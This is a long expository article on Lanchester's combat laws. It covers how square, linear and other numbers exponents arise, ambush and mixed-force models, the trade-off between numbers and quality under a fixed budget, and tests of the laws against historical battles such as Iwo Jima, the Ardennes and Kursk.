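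The small force is protected here because the model assumes that extra enemies add nothing to its losses, as if each of its units had only one attacker at a time. MacKay presents this protection as a feature of "target-rich" battles, but the small force has plenty of targets under the square law too, and loses. For the assumption to hold, something such as terrain, short range or poor coordination has to keep the rest of the larger force from shooting. Otherwise the square law applies from the start.

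### Ambushes

So far both sides have fought under the same conditions, but in an ambush one side is hidden and the other exposed. In *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* (1962), S. J. Deitchman analyzed this case to explain why regular armies had needed such large forces to defeat guerrillas. According to Taylor, history suggested that they needed more than ten times as many troops as the guerrillas.

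In an earlier model, H. K. Weiss assumed that the armies fight a series of separate battles in small groups, with aimed fire on both sides. A group of m soldiers has a strength of am², and an army of A soldiers contains A/m such groups, so the army's total strength is amA. This gives the linear law if the soldiers fight one at a time, and the square law if the whole army fights as a single group.

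Deitchman was not satisfied with the result. If regular soldiers are four times as numerous overall and twice as effective, the guerrillas can match them only by fighting in groups eight times as large as those they attack. But guerrillas had often won with equal or smaller local numbers. He concluded that they must have had some other advantage, and proposed that it was the ambush.

In his model, A ambushers are hidden and B soldiers are in plain view. The ambushers use aimed fire. The exposed soldiers fire back blindly into the area where they think the ambushers are:

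dB/dt = −aA and dA/dt = −cAB.

Dividing the equations and adding up the changes gives

2aA − cB² = constant,

so the ambushers win if 2aA₀ is greater than cB₀². The exposed side's numbers count as a square and the hidden side's only once. This may sound like a disadvantage for the ambushers, but c is usually tiny.

The coefficients a and c have different units, so dividing a by c gives a number of soldiers, not a measure of which side has the better soldiers. The coefficient a is the number of exposed soldiers that one ambusher hits per minute. The coefficient c is the share of the ambushing force that one exposed soldier hits per minute, and it depends on how much ground the ambushers might be hiding in.

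In one of Taylor's examples, two ambushers hide in an area of 1,600 square feet, each exposing a target of one square foot. Both sides fire at the same rate. An ambusher's shot has a 0.1 probability of hitting, while a shot fired blindly into the area has a one in 1,600 probability of hitting any particular ambusher. Then a/c is 0.1 × 1,600 = 160 soldiers, and the two ambushers can match a force of √(2 × 160 × 2), or about 25. If both sides used aimed fire in the open, each of the two would have to be about 156 times as effective as an opponent to match 25.

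If the number of exposed soldiers doubles to 50, it takes eight ambushers to beat them from the same 1,600 square feet. If the ambushers keep the same spacing and so spread over more ground, four are enough.

With so few ambushers, luck matters a lot. *Winning Probability in an Ambush Engagement* (Kisi and Hirose, 1966) adds chance to the model. In Taylor's example, when B exposed soldiers are left, the probability that the next casualty is an ambusher is B/(B + 160). Calculating the fight one casualty at a time gives the two ambushers about a 41% chance of destroying all 25 soldiers. A third ambusher in the same area raises that chance to about 67%.

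In the model, the exposed soldiers cannot see the ambushers at any point in the fight, which favours the ambushers. Taylor describes a later version, by Schaffer in 1965, in which the soldiers take cover after the initial shock and their return fire gradually changes from area fire to aimed fire. To keep their advantage, the ambushers then have to win quickly or withdraw. Deitchman's equations are therefore best suited to the first minutes of an ambush, and his figure for how many soldiers a few men can destroy is an upper estimate.

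Deitchman also suggested that regular armies lay ambushes themselves. But *A Lanchester Model of Guerrilla Warfare* concludes that the large overall force ratios needed to defeat guerrillas are extremely hard to reduce.

### Choosing the conditions

Lanchester saw that an army can sometimes change which law applies by moving. He imagined 100 men with machine guns against 1,200 with ordinary rifles, and assumed that one machine gun does as much damage as 16 rifles. At long range, with both forces spread over a front of the same length, each side can only fire into the area where the enemy is. The machine-gunners' strength is then 16 × 100 = 1,600, and the riflemen's is 1,200. The riflemen lose 16 men for each machine-gunner they hit, so 25 machine-gunners remain when the riflemen are all gone.

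At close range, every man is an individual target. The strengths are now 16 × 100² = 160,000 and 1,200² = 1,440,000, so the riflemen are nine times as strong. Even if they lose 600 men while closing in and the machine-gunners lose nobody, the remaining riflemen have a strength of 600² = 360,000 and win with about 447 men left. Lanchester concluded, to his own surprise, that a force facing a weapon as deadly as the machine gun may have to get close to it whatever its losses.

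The riflemen need to arrive with more than 400 men, so they can lose almost two-thirds of their force on the way and still have enough. Lanchester simply assumed that they would lose half, which is the weakest part of the argument. Men crossing open ground are much easier to see than men behind machine guns, so the approach may resemble Deitchman's ambush more than an even exchange of area fire. The riflemen could then all be dead before the square law applied.

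If each unit on the smaller side is 16 times as effective, the winner depends on which law applies only when that side is outnumbered by between four and 16 to one, as in Lanchester's example of 12 to one. Within this range, the larger force wins under the square law and the smaller one under the linear law. Below four to one, the smaller force wins under both laws, and above 16 to one it loses under both.

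The larger force should therefore look for open ground, good visibility and a range at which all its units can aim. The smaller force should look for distance, cover and narrow places where few enemies can attack at once. Some ants appear to force larger colonies into duels. MacKay gives the example of tanks that spread out and hide along the edge of a wood, where they can aim at the enemy but the enemy can only fire into the trees. An enemy who finds the tanks can attack them separately, so they must be able to regroup quickly.

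A force with better units does not always benefit from avoiding aimed fire. With Lanchester's figures, 100 machine-gunners facing 100 riflemen lose about three men under aimed fire and about six under area fire, because aimed fire destroys the riflemen before they can do much damage. The 100 machine-gunners lose fewer men under aimed fire at close range as long as they face fewer than about 188 riflemen.

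Which law applies also affects how a commander should divide an army. Slavík and Švigler proved that under the linear law, a commander who has to clear several battlefields will have the same total number of survivors however the army is divided, as long as each part is large enough to win.

Lanchester expected the square law to hold best at sea, where gunners always aim at a particular ship and ships can't hide or dig in. He expected the same in the air, where aircraft can attack a target from above and below as well as from every side. He thought special conditions on land would often hide the law's effect.

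Slavík and Švigler also give a general rule for the numbers exponent, which covers most of these cases. If the enemy's loss rate is proportional to a side's numbers raised to the power p, and the side's own loss rate is proportional to its numbers raised to the power q, the exponent is 1 + p − q. For aimed fire, p is 1 and q is 0, so the exponent is 2. For a duelling line of fixed width both are 0, and for area fire over fixed ground both are 1, so the exponent is 1 in both cases. In an ambush, the two sides have different exponents.

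In the table, A wins if the quantity in the third column is greater than the one in the fourth. The coefficients for each kind of fighting are defined above.

| Conditions | Law | Strength of A | Strength of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aimed fire, with every unit in action | Square | aA² | bB² |
| One-to-one duels | Linear | aA | bB |
| Area fire over fixed ground | Linear | aA | bB |
| Area fire, with the same space for every soldier | Linear during the battle, square in the starting numbers | aA² | bB² |
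| Scarce targets that take a long time to find | Linear | aA | bB |
| At most k attackers per target, and A outnumbers B by more than k to one | Linear until the force ratio falls to k, then square | akA | bB |
| Ambush, with A hidden and B exposed | Linear for A, square for B | 2aA | cB² |

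## The exchange rate between numbers and quality

Under aimed fire, two forces are equally strong when aA² = bB². If B has N times as many units as A, this becomes

a/b = N².

A force that faces three times its own numbers therefore needs nine times the enemy's effectiveness to match it, and one that faces ten times its numbers needs 100 times. Winning takes slightly more, so Panchev and Vitanov (2008), in *Mathematical models of intergroup conflicts*, correct the usual wording of the rule to say that an army must be more than four times as effective to stop another twice its size.

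Under the same equation, the two sides break even when the weaker side has √(a/b) units for each stronger one, so a unit that is 100 times as effective is worth ten weaker ones.

### Why 63 machine-gunners cannot replace 1,000 riflemen

Lanchester asked how many machine-gunners could replace a battalion of 1,000 riflemen if one machine gun does as much damage as 16 rifles. Under the square law, equal strength requires 16n² = 1,000², which gives n = 250. Dividing 1,000 by 16 gives only about 63 machine guns, which is enough to match the battalion's firepower but not its strength.

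The extra men are needed because each man in a smaller force draws more fire. Suppose the enemy also has 1,000 riflemen. They can aim one rifle at each man in a battalion of 1,000, but four at each of 250 machine-gunners, so a machine-gunner lasts only a quarter as long as a rifleman would. He shoots 16 times as effectively for a quarter of the time, which makes him worth four riflemen.

If there are only 63 machine-gunners, each one draws the fire of about 16 rifles and lasts about a sixteenth as long, so he does the work of a single rifleman. The 63 start with as much firepower as the enemy, but they lose it so quickly that they destroy only about 32 of the 1,000 riflemen.

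Lanchester compared these conditions to the Boer War, in which sniping at individual men was common. If both sides could only fire into an area, the linear law would apply and 63 machine-gunners would be just enough.

### Firepower and toughness

The machine-gunner in this example has a better weapon than a rifleman but is just as easy to kill. *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat* (Davis, 1995), a report for the research organization RAND, describes the coefficients a and b as reflecting both the lethality of the shooters and the vulnerability of the targets, so they do not show the two separately.

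To separate the two, let f be the firepower of one of A's units, meaning the damage it does per unit of time, and let g be its toughness, the damage it can absorb before it is lost. Let f′ and g′ be the same quantities for B. Then

a = f/g′ and b = f′/g.

Substituting these into aA² = bB² and multiplying both sides by gg′ gives

fgA² = f′g′B².

Under the square law, a force's strength is therefore its firepower times its toughness times the square of its numbers. The linear law uses the same product without squaring the numbers.

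Suppose a new unit has twice the firepower and twice the toughness of an old one. The product fg is four times as large, so under the square law the new unit is worth √4 = 2 old ones. Two old units side by side also have twice the firepower of one and take twice as much fire to destroy. Under the linear law, the new unit is worth four old ones. In a series of duels, for example, it kills each opponent in half the time and survives twice as long, so it kills four times as many.

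The common slogan that doubling numbers is worth quadrupling quality holds only if "quality" means firepower alone, toughness alone, or the product of the two. If doubling quality means doubling both firepower and toughness, it is worth the same as doubling numbers. To match an enemy with ten times its numbers, a force needs either 100 times the firepower or ten times the firepower and ten times the toughness. 63 machine-gunners could replace the battalion if they were also 16 times as hard to kill.

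Whether firepower and toughness improve together depends on the technology. A better rifle does not protect the person holding it, whereas a larger warship can carry both heavier guns and thicker armour. Lanchester recognized that a ship's value depends on its armour as well as its guns. For battleships with similar armour, he suggested comparing the weight of shot each could fire per minute, or the energy of that fire. He also warned that one ship may be stronger than another at long range and weaker at short range, in which case no single number can describe its quality.

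Under area fire, the value of toughness depends on a vehicle's size. A vehicle that can absorb twice as many hits but is also twice as large a target survives no longer than the smaller vehicle, because shells falling at random hit it twice as often.

Cover has the same effect as toughness. According to an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's numbers. Davis points out that under the square law, this implies a ninefold difference between the two coefficients. If prepared positions make the defenders three times as hard to hit, and crossing open ground makes the attackers three times as easy to hit, the defenders have a ninefold advantage without being better soldiers. Davis would apply the rule only to a frontal attack on prepared positions in good defensive terrain, with equally competent forces on both sides.

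These calculations use the numbers of the forces that meet in combat, which can differ greatly from the totals. Davis estimates that an attacker may need only about 1.5 times the defender's total numbers, even if the three-to-one rule holds in each sector of a front. In a simplified case, if the defender spreads 100 units evenly over two sectors, an attacker with 150 can send nearly all of them to one sector and outnumber the defender there by about three to one.

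Albanese (1986) gives a more extreme example in *Can "High Tech" Subordinate Numerical Superiority?*, a US Air Force report about the Soviet Union's larger forces. Suppose 1,000 soldiers face 2,000, and each of the 1,000 is six times as effective. The 1,000 would win a single battle, because six is more than 2². But suppose the larger army can send 200 men at a time against isolated groups of 20. At ten to one, the 20 would have to be 100 times as effective to hold out. The larger army loses about six men in each raid, so it can destroy the better force in 50 raids and lose only about 300. The example assumes that the 20 never receive help and that the raiders always find them, but it shows that a sixfold advantage does little for a scattered army.

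### Exponents other than one and two

The rule that the numbers exponent is 1 + p − q follows from a more general set of equations, of which the square and linear laws are two cases. J. Bracken proposed them in 1995 in a study of the Ardennes campaign of the Second World War, and MacKay describes them. In the notation used here, they are

dA/dt = −bA^q B^p and dB/dt = −aA^p B^q.

Dividing one equation by the other and rearranging gives

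bB^(p−q) dB = aA^(p−q) dA.

Adding up the changes from the start of the fight then gives

aA^x − bB^x = constant, where x = 1 + p − q.

This x is the numbers exponent. For area fire it is 1, although MacKay's paper prints it as 0 by a slip.

The slip matters because an exponent of 0 would mean that numbers had no effect on which side came out ahead. Panchev and Vitanov solve a case in which the exponent is 0 because each side's losses are proportional to the enemy's numbers times the square of its own. The more effective side eventually becomes the larger one, however badly outnumbered it was at the start. In another of their models, each side's losses are proportional to the square of the enemy's numbers times its own numbers. The square law still holds, since only the difference between p and q affects the exponent.

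A force that faces N times its own numbers needs N^x times the enemy's effectiveness. The table gives this figure for several exponents.

| Numbers exponent | Facing 2 times its numbers | Facing 10 times | Facing 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.6 | 5 | 25 |
| 1 | 2 | 10 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 2.8 | 32 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 100 | 10,000 |

Even a large error in the exponent changes the quality required by a factor of only 2.5 at two to one, but by a factor of about 400 at 100 to one. Predicting whether a huge number of weak units can beat a few very strong ones therefore requires a good estimate of the exponent. If firepower and toughness improve equally, each needs to increase only by the square root of the figure in the table, which is between 5 and 100 times at 100 to one.

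The value of 0.7 comes from D. S. Hartley's analysis of a range of battles. According to MacKay, this analysis suggests that p is 0.45 and q is 0.75, although fitted exponents vary enormously from one battle to another. With an exponent below 1, an army would become stronger by sending its two halves into battle one after the other, which is the opposite of Lanchester's advice to concentrate. At 0.7, the gain would be 23%.

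### What counts as a unit

Lanchester was flexible about units. In his examples, a unit could be a man, a battery of guns, a battleship or an aeroplane. Under the square law, this freedom does no harm, as the example of counting in platoons showed. If each group of m soldiers has m times the firepower and m times the toughness of one soldier, the army's strength is

(mf)(mg)(A/m)² = fgA²,

which is the same as before.

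The same calculation under the linear law gives (mf)(mg)(A/m) = mfgA, so counting soldiers in tens appears to make an army ten times as strong. In duels, this increase is real if the ten take on each opponent together. If they fight ten separate duels, it is an error, because no opponent faces all ten and no soldier has the toughness of ten. Under area fire, ten soldiers present ten times as large a target as one, which cancels the group's extra toughness and leaves its strength unchanged. An analyst using the linear law therefore has to find out which units fight separately.

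Grouping can also change how well soldiers fight. MacKay's example is an infantry section of about ten men that rides in an armoured personnel carrier. The vehicle protects the men against other infantry, but it also brings them into a battle between armoured vehicles, where they face different weapons. Their effectiveness and toughness depend on which enemy they meet, so a single pair of coefficients can't describe both battles.

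### Mixed forces

Most armies contain several kinds of unit. Helmer-Hirschberg extended Lanchester's equations to such mixed forces in *Combat between heterogeneous forces*, written for RAND in 1947. Cangiotti and colleagues trace the extension to a later article by John Lepingwell in 1987.

Adding up the strengths of different units is difficult. Suppose a force has 100 machine-gunners and 600 riflemen. As before, a machine-gunner has 16 times the firepower of a rifleman and is no harder to kill. How many riflemen alone would be as strong as this force?

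Lanchester's rule is to take the square root of each unit's strength, add up the roots and square the total. In a force of 100 machine-gunners and 600 riflemen, each machine-gunner counts as √16 = 4, so the roots add up to 400 + 600 = 1,000, and the force is as strong as 1,000 riflemen.

MacKay, following Lepingwell, finds that this is wrong when enemy fire falls evenly on everybody. Both groups then shrink by the same percentage, so the average effectiveness of the survivors never changes, and the mixed force behaves like a uniform one with that average effectiveness. Here the total effectiveness is 16 × 100 + 600 = 2,200, and the average is 2,200/700, or about 3.14. The strength is (2,200/700) × 700² = 1,540,000, equal to that of about 1,241 riflemen.

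MacKay rejects the method of weighted totals, which here counts each machine-gunner as 16 men and squares the total of 2,200. This overstates the strength of the force by a factor of more than three. MacKay cites a 1987 article on misapplications of the square law in which Thomas Homer-Dixon criticized this kind of calculation.

| Rule | Calculation | Number of riflemen with equal strength |
|---|---|---|
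| Lanchester's sum of square roots | (100 × 4 + 600)² | 1,000 |
| Average effectiveness | 2,200 × 700 | 1,241 |
| Weighted total, squared | 2,200² | 2,200 |

The three rules differ because they imply different things about toughness. Lanchester's rule would be correct if a machine-gunner had four times a rifleman's firepower and four times his toughness, making him equivalent to four riflemen whichever targets the enemy chose. The weighted total would be correct if both figures were 16. Lanchester's example was a mixed fleet, and his rule may be a better approximation than the average for warships whose armour increases in step with their guns.

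A score of 16 is therefore meaningless unless we know what it measures. Davis notes that some of RAND's computer models adjust the scores of forces for quality. The modellers then have to calibrate these scores to produce the same losses as adjusting the coefficients would. Davis considers it cleaner to leave the numbers unadjusted and account for quality in the coefficients.

The average rule also depends on the enemy being unable or unwilling to choose targets. If the enemy riflemen can recognize the machine-gunners, they should shoot them first. While the machine-gunners fall from 100 to zero, all 600 riflemen keep firing, and the square of the enemy's numbers drops by

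16 × 100² + 2 × 600 × 100 = 280,000.

The 600 riflemen then reduce it by another 600² = 360,000. The total is 640,000, so the mixed force is only as strong as 800 riflemen. If the enemy shoots the riflemen first, the same calculation makes the force as strong as 1,562 riflemen, which is almost four times the strength under the square law.

Later research has concentrated on this problem. According to *Optimising structure in a networked Lanchester Model for Fires and Manoeuvre* (2021), Kaup and colleagues pointed out in 2005 that fire has to shift abruptly when one type of target runs out, which the earlier equations for mixed forces missed. Cangiotti and colleagues also cite work by MacKay in 2009, and by Lin and MacKay in 2014, on how best to distribute fire.

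When the enemy cannot tell the units apart, even an unarmed unit adds strength. Suppose the force of 700 adds a decoy that looks like a soldier and takes as much fire to destroy. The total effectiveness stays at 2,200 but the number of targets rises to 701, so strength increases by 2,200. A rifleman would add 2,901. The decoy is therefore worth about three-quarters of a rifleman, because in this force most of a rifleman's value comes from drawing fire away from the machine-gunners.

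### Spending a fixed budget

An army with a fixed budget has to give up some numbers to get better units. If the budget is M and each unit costs C, it can buy M/C units. Writing Q for the quality of a unit, which is its firepower times its toughness, the strength of the force is

Q × (M/C)^x.

For small changes, the percentage change in strength is the percentage change in Q minus x times the percentage change in C. A 1% improvement in quality is therefore worth buying if it raises the unit cost by less than 1/x percent. This limit is 0.5% under the square law, 1% under the linear law, about 0.67% at an exponent of 1.5, and about 1.4% at an exponent of 0.7.

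For larger changes, an improvement is worth buying if the ratio of new to old quality exceeds the ratio of new to old cost raised to the power x. Suppose a new gunsight makes a tank 50% more effective. Under the square law, it is worth paying up to 22% more per tank, since 1.22² is about 1.5. Under the linear law, the limit is 50% more.

Albanese concluded that if cost is proportional to capability, a high-technology force costs more than a larger, simpler one of equal strength. Under the square law, a force with half the numbers needs four times the quality, so each unit costs four times as much and the whole force costs twice as much. This follows from the budget rule, because each 1% increase in quality raises the cost of a unit by 1%, twice the square-law limit. Under the linear law, the two forces would cost the same. Albanese doubted that costs would be exactly proportional in practice.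 A technologically advanced country may have to pay higher wages, but it can also automate production.

Quality also depends on toughness, so a warship with twice the firepower and twice the toughness of another has four times the quality. If it costs twice as much, a fixed budget buys equally strong fleets of either type under the square law, but under the linear law the fleet of more expensive ships is twice as strong.

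Many of the costs of a unit have nothing to do with quality. A vehicle needs an engine, a radio and a hull before it can carry any weapon at all. Suppose these cost $100,000, and every additional $1,000 buys one unit of firepower. Toughness stays the same. With a budget of $12 million, the options include these:

| Weapons per vehicle | Vehicles | Strength under the square law | Strength under the linear law |
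|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 80 | 320,000 | 4,000 |
| $100,000 | 60 | 360,000 | 6,000 |
| $200,000 | 40 | 320,000 | 8,000 |

Under the square law, the army should spend as much on a vehicle's weapons as on the rest of the vehicle. At an exponent of 1.5, it should spend twice as much on the weapons as on the rest. Under the linear law, it should keep adding weapons as long as each extra $1,000 adds the same firepower. In reality, a vehicle eventually runs out of room for weapons, and each improvement costs more than the last.

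*Defence Acquisition and Procurement*, a survey of how governments buy weapons, explains that the average cost of a unit falls as production increases. The manufacturer can spread the cost of research over more units, and workers become more efficient with practice. An army that buys fewer but better units loses some of these savings. If doubling production reduces the average cost by 10%, for example, the square-law limit falls from 0.5% to about 0.42%, and the linear-law limit falls from 1% to about 0.85%.

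Research can also make quality cheap for a large buyer, because the buyer pays for a design only once. Under the square law, a 1% gain in quality is worth spending about 0.5% of the production budget on research, if the new design costs no more to build. On a budget of $10 billion, that is $50 million. A country with a tenth of the budget could justify spending only $5 million on the same improvement.

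Some units need many people who never fight. In the preface to Lanchester's book, Major-General David Henderson, who was in charge of British military aeronautics, objected to comparing one aeroplane with one cavalryman. An aeroplane needed about 12 officers and men and cost more than 20 horses. The ground crew are not units in the model if the enemy can't reach them, but the cost of an aeroplane should include them.

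MacKay calculates how many soldiers an army should assign to support. Suppose giving each fighting soldier 10% more support makes him about 5% more effective. Under the square law, the army is strongest with a quarter of its people in support, which matches the traditional arrangement of one headquarters company for every three fighting companies. Under the linear law, the best share would be half, because taking a soldier out of the fighting line reduces the army's strength less.

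Reliability matters more than it may seem, because a unit that breaks down before the battle neither shoots nor draws fire. If 80% of an army's tanks reach the battle instead of 70%, its strength under the square law is 31% higher. *Defence Acquisition and Procurement* cites Kirkpatrick's 2021 study of the American Civil War, which concluded that the number of fighting units matters less than their ability to get into action and inflict losses. Getting more units into action raises the numbers in Lanchester's equations, so that part of the finding is consistent with the square law.

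Speed and range, which do not appear in the equations, are harder to value. In *Scaling and Trade-offs in Multi-agent Autonomous Systems*, Clark, Mudrik and colleagues (2026) use simulations to estimate how such qualities trade off against numbers. In one set of simulated battles between drone swarms, they varied the number of drones and the range and rate of fire of their weapons. They then looked for a formula that combined all of these into a single "effective swarm size" and predicted which side would win. With such a formula, a designer can work out how many extra drones would make up for a shorter range. Clark and colleagues stress that the formulas are properties of their simulations, and that checking them against real drones is a separate task.

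The budget rule maximizes strength, but a government may also care how many people it loses. Suppose it can fight 800 enemy riflemen with either 1,000 riflemen of the same quality or 500 soldiers who are each four times as effective. The two forces are equally strong, and in a fight to the finish either would lose 40% of its members. Each soldier therefore faces the same risk, but the larger force loses 400 people and the smaller one loses 200. Albanese looked only at each soldier's chance of survival, and concluded that greater numbers can sometimes save lives as effectively as new technology. A government that counts total deaths might reasonably pay more for the smaller force than the budget rule allows.

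## How well the laws fit human battles

How much an army should spend on quality depends on the numbers exponent, but surprisingly few people have tried to estimate it from real battles. The Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) describes Lanchester theory as almost a separate branch of applied mathematics, with relatively little testing of its basic claim that losses depend on the size of the forces.

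The simplest test needs only the numbers and losses on each side. If two armies are equally good, an exponent of x means that

(A's losses)/(B's losses) = (B/A)^(x−1).

Under the square law, an army with twice the enemy's numbers loses half as many men as the enemy. Under the linear law it loses as many as the enemy, and with an exponent below 1 it loses more. These loss ratios are exact at any one moment and nearly right for a whole battle, as long as neither army loses more than about a quarter of its men.

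### Osipov's 38 battles

Osipov studied 38 battles, ranging from Austerlitz in 1805 to Mukden in 1905, and took most of them from a Russian military encyclopedia. He left out sieges and fights against strongly entrenched defenders or irregular troops. The larger army won 28 of the battles, and in 21 it lost fewer men than its opponent.

A single battle depends on leadership, weapons and terrain as well as numbers, so Osipov added the battles together, hoping these other factors would cancel out. The larger armies had 4.65 million men in total and lost 603,000 killed and wounded. The smaller armies had 3.36 million and lost 692,000. He then took the smaller armies' losses as given and calculated what the larger armies should have lost, first with the square law and then with an exponent of 3/2. He did not try the linear law, which would make the two sides' losses equal.

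| Battles | Larger armies' actual losses | Square law | Exponent of 3/2 | Linear law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 38 | 603,000 | 495,000 | 599,000 | 692,000 |
| 15 in which the larger army had at most 75,000 men | 121,000 | 120,000 | 147,000 | 168,000 |
| 13 in which the larger army had at least 150,000 men | 310,000 | 246,000 | 299,000 | 348,000 |

In total across all 38 battles, an exponent of 3/2 comes within 4,000 men of the true figure. The linear law overshoots by 89,000, which is slightly closer than the square law, which falls short by 108,000. The exponent that reproduces the totals is about 1.4.

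None of the exponents predicts losses accurately for a single battle. The larger army lost about 16,000 men on average, and the typical error was about 9,300 with the square law and 8,800 with an exponent of 3/2. Osipov calculated that chance would produce a shortfall as large as the square law's less than 3% of the time. Counting equally large errors in the other direction raises the figure to about 6%, which is suggestive but not decisive evidence against an exponent of 2.

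The result also depends on whose figures one uses. In a footnote, Osipov added up 55 battles from a book by an Austrian officer, Captain Berndt. The larger armies had about 4.78 million men and lost 472,000, while the smaller ones had about 3.27 million and lost 489,000. Osipov took these totals as support for his general claim that larger armies lose fewer men, but they support it only slightly. The same calculation gives an exponent of about 1.1, which is much closer to the linear law than to his own figure.

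### Osipov's reasons for the gap

Osipov listed ten reasons why the square law might fail. Six of them can favour either side: leadership, morale, the share of troops held in reserve, artillery, the quality of weapons and new means of protection. These six explain why results varied from battle to battle, but not why the larger armies as a group lost more than the square law predicts.

He explained this by noting that the larger army usually attacks, and so crosses open ground against men in prepared positions. In six large battles between 1870 and 1905, the attackers lost 180,000 men, about 50% more than the 118,000 that his 3/2 rule predicts. At Plevna in 1877, which he had left out of his list, 24,000 Russians with 100 guns attacked fortifications held by 18,000 Turks with 60 guns. The Russians lost 7,500 men and the Turks 1,200. Counting each gun as 100 riflemen, he calculated from the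 square law that the Turks were about eight times as effective as the Russians.

Crowding also works against a larger army, since a dense formation is easier to hit. If formation density grows with the square root of an army's numbers, the exponent is exactly 3/2. Osipov gave no measurements of density, so this shows only that crowding could produce his result.

He also argued that modern fronts had become too long. When an army stretches over hundreds of kilometres, extra men lengthen the line and have nobody in front of them to shoot at. This fits the pattern in the table, where the square law is almost exactly right for the smaller armies and clearly wrong for the largest. His remaining reason, encirclement, favours the larger army, but he thought it had less effect than the others.

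Osipov expected longer-ranged weapons to bring large battles back towards the square law. His evidence was that the law worked better for the 11 battles from 1866 onwards, where it predicts 186,000 losses for the larger armies against an actual 198,000. This improvement comes from one battle, Königgrätz in 1866, where the Prussians lost 10,000 men and the Austrians 43,000, although the armies were almost equal in size. Osipov cites it as a case of superior weapons. Without Königgrätz, the square law predicts about 145,000 losses against an actual 188,000, a shortfall proportionally about as large as in the earlier battles.

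He examined Austerlitz more closely because it seemed to contradict him. The Allies had 83,000 men against 75,000 French, yet they lost 27,000 and the French only 12,000. If it is treated as one battle between equally good armies, the square law predicts Allied losses of about 11,000. But Napoleon fought the Allied forces separately, with 40,000 men against 20,000, 20,000 against 15,000 and 40,000 against 30,000. (These French forces add up to more than the whole army, presumably because some units fought more than once.) With these figures the square law predicts 21,000 Allied losses, which is much closer to the actual number.

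Osipov's breakdown of battles illustrates well how army totals can hide the numbers that actually fought each other. It is weaker support for the square law, because he did not break down the battles that already fit his theory.

### Iwo Jima

The next serious test came almost 40 years later, when *A Verification of Lanchester's Law* (Engel, 1954) applied the square law to the American capture of Iwo Jima in 1945. The battle suits the equations unusually well. About 21,500 Japanese soldiers defended the island for 36 days, with no reinforcements and almost no survivors. The Americans landed 54,000 troops at the start, another 6,000 on the third day and 13,000 on the sixth, and they recorded their losses every day.

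With A for the Americans and B for the Japanese, Engel's equations are

dA/dt = P − bB and dB/dt = −aA,

where P is the number of American reinforcements arriving per day. He estimated a by dividing the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American numbers. This gave 0.0106, or one Japanese soldier for each American every 94 days. A similar calculation from the American losses gave 0.0544 for b, or one American for each Japanese soldier every 18 days. On these figures, the dug-in defenders were about five times as effective as the attackers. Under the square law, each defender was therefore worth √5.1, or about 2.3, attackers, and the Americans landed 3.4 for each defender.

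Engel compared his curve with the American records by eye and thought that it fitted well. Stymfal measured the fit in *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law Using Battle of Iwo Jima* (2022) and agreed. Engel's equations give 51,916 Americans in action on the last day, and the actual number was 52,135. Robert Samz found in *Some Comments on Engel's "A Verification of Lanchester's Law"* (1972) that revised data for the battle also fitted closely.

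Part of this agreement is automatic, because Engel calculated his coefficients from the total losses. Only the shape of the curve between the first and last days tests the square law, and many other laws give nearly the same shape. Stymfal simulated the battle more than three billion times with different coefficients and exponents. In the general equations for each side's loss rate, p is the exponent of the enemy's numbers and q is the exponent of the side's own numbers. R² measures the fit to the American figures, where 1 is a perfect fit.

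| Law | p | q | Numbers exponent | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.994 |
| Linear | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.903 |
| Logarithmic | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.941 |
| Best fit found | 1.05 | 0 | 2.05 | 0.995 |

Under the logarithmic law, an army's losses depend only on its own size, as they might in an epidemic. This law gives the Japanese no influence on American losses, yet its R² is 0.94, higher than the linear law's. A high R² is easy to get here because the American numbers jump when reinforcements land and then fall gradually, and every model receives the reinforcements as an input.

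A wide range of values of p and q has an R² above 0.99. Stymfal attributes this to the missing Japanese records. Nobody knows how many defenders were left on any day between the first and the last, so modellers can choose whatever curve for them best explains the American losses.

The choice of law also changes the estimate of how effective the defenders were. Each side lost about 21,000 men. Under the linear law, these nearly equal losses imply that an American and a Japanese soldier were equally effective, whereas under the square law the Japanese soldier was five times as effective. Iwo Jima therefore shows that the square law can describe a fight to the finish, but not that fighting strength depended on the square of numbers.

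### The Ardennes, Kursk and Inchon–Seoul

A better test needs daily figures for both armies, which Bracken (1995) noted are very rare. In *Lanchester models of the ardennes campaign*, he used a new database of the German offensive in the Ardennes and the Allied response, covering 15 December 1944 to 16 January 1945. He combined each army's tanks, armoured personnel carriers, artillery and soldiers into a single weighted figure, and added a factor for whichever side was attacking that day. According to Stymfal's review of the literature, the linear law fitted best, and the attacker had an advantage.

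Ronald Fricker's *Attrition Models of the Ardennes Campaign* (1998) did not support this result. Fricker used data from the entire campaign, added air sorties and estimated the coefficients by a different method, and found that neither the linear law nor the square law fitted. Stymfal gives Fricker's best values as p = 0 and q = 3, which means that an army's losses depend on the cube of its own strength and not on the enemy's strength.

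The rule that the numbers exponent is 1 + p − q gives an exponent of −2, which would mean that an army becomes stronger by reducing its numbers. A more likely explanation for the result is that commanders send more troops where the fighting is heaviest, so troop numbers and losses rise and fall together without one causing the other.

In *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes*, Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes tested a wide range of exponents and coefficients for the Ardennes and for Kursk, the tank battle of July 1943. They found that many different combinations fit about equally well, which explains why earlier researchers had reached such different results from the same data. None of the square, linear and logarithmic laws fit particularly well or consistently better than the others.

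The choice of law still matters. With suitable coefficients, the laws give similar curves for a past battle in which the force ratio changed only moderately, but they give very different predictions when one side outnumbers the other ten to one.

Later work on Kursk found somewhat better fits. Stymfal reports that Lucas and Dinges got the best results from the linear law, after restricting the data to combat units and dividing the battle into its natural phases. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (Das, 2019) gives tank losses that show why the phases are needed. On 8 July, the Soviets lost 315 tanks and the Germans 108, or about three to one. At Prokhorovka four days later, the losses were 414 and 98, or more than four to one. The kind of battle had changed, and a single pair of coefficients has to average over both kinds.

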